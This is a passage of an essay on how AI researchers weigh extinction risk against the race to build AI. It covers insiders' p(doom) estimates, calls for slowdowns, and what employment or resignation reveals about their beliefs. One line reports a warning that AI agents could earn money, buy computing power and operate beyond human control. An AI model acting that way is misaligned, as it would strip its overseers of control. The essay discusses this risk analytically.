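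Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) of AI agents that could earn money, buy computing power and operate beyond human control. He thought a real loss of control was entirely possible if nobody acted.

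Company leaders then called for slower development. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, describes growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to act on the warnings. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Limiting the pace of progress could preserve an American lead, so a Chinese official could doubt the motive for the proposal without denying that AI is dangerous.

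### The reasons people give

Rivalry is the most common public argument against slowing down. Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Axios quotes the Treasury's version, that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. Neither statement includes a high p(doom), and people who think the danger is small can also oppose a pause for this reason, so neither is an example of expecting a catastrophe and still favoring a race.

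Amodei comes closer. In 2023 he said the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization might be between 10% and 25%, and in early 2026 he used the rivalry argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. But in September he proposed a coordinated slowdown, which someone who wanted speed for its own sake would have had little reason to do. The proposal better fits a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. It isn't conclusive evidence of his motives, because his company could also benefit from limits on its competitors.

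Coxon rejected Anthropic's other reason, its "calculated bet" on having careful developers at the frontier. Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Someone could accept the general argument for taking part and still leave if they no longer believed their employer was more careful than the company that would replace it.

Other people want superintelligence to arrive much later. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They would slow research, make companies more open about their work, and spread power among more companies and countries.

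Almost no prominent insiders publicly give the hope of a longer life as their main reason for accepting a high risk. That reason appears mostly in essays such as Decker's and in anonymous forum posts. People at AI companies may share it privately, so the public record can't show how common it is.

Decker, who would accept a substantial risk of extinction to get AGI, is a better example of the combined view than any of these insiders. Hubinger and Nanda give high estimates of the risk without calling for faster development, while Amodei and Kokotajlo want development to slow down. Many open supporters of faster development consider the danger small. Field mentions the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

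### What a job at an AI developer reveals

A fisherman may keep fishing a shrinking stock while campaigning for a limit on everyone's catch. If he alone stopped, others would catch the fish. His work shows that he would rather fish than stay home while others fish, but his campaign is better evidence of what he wants for the whole fishery.

The same distinction applies to AI researchers. Pachocki has said that automating scientific discovery is one of OpenAI's main priorities, and the company plans to build automated researchers that improve AI. He also signed a statement asking for the tools to slow automated AI research. These positions are consistent if he thinks OpenAI should keep up for as long as its competitors continue. We can't tell whether he wants the world to go faster without knowing what he would do if everyone could reliably stop.

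Where people work provides some evidence about what they believe. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies are more likely than researchers elsewhere to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. In Field's survey, industry researchers rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among safety researchers. The views of many people who work on AI and want it quickly are therefore not puzzling, because they don't expect a catastrophe.

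An engineer who makes models more capable is more directly responsible for the speed of AI development than a colleague who tests their safety. But safety work can make AI easier to sell, and a safety researcher may believe that only advanced systems are worth studying. Salaries and company shares give both a reason to stay, whatever pace they think is best for the world.

Resigning is better evidence of what someone believes than staying, because people who leave usually give something up. Coxon's departure is strong evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show that those who stayed are less afraid, since he said many of them share his fears. But if the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with racing, even if nobody changes their mind.

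*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes surveying researchers about both their beliefs and the circumstances in which they would act on their concerns. Such a survey could also measure the combined view by asking each respondent for their p(doom) if development continues at full speed, their p(doom) if all developers slow down, which course they prefer, and why. If 1,000 randomly chosen employees answered and 5% held the combined view, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The answers would have to be anonymous, because employees might not want their managers to know that they fear the company's product, or their colleagues to know that they still want it sooner.
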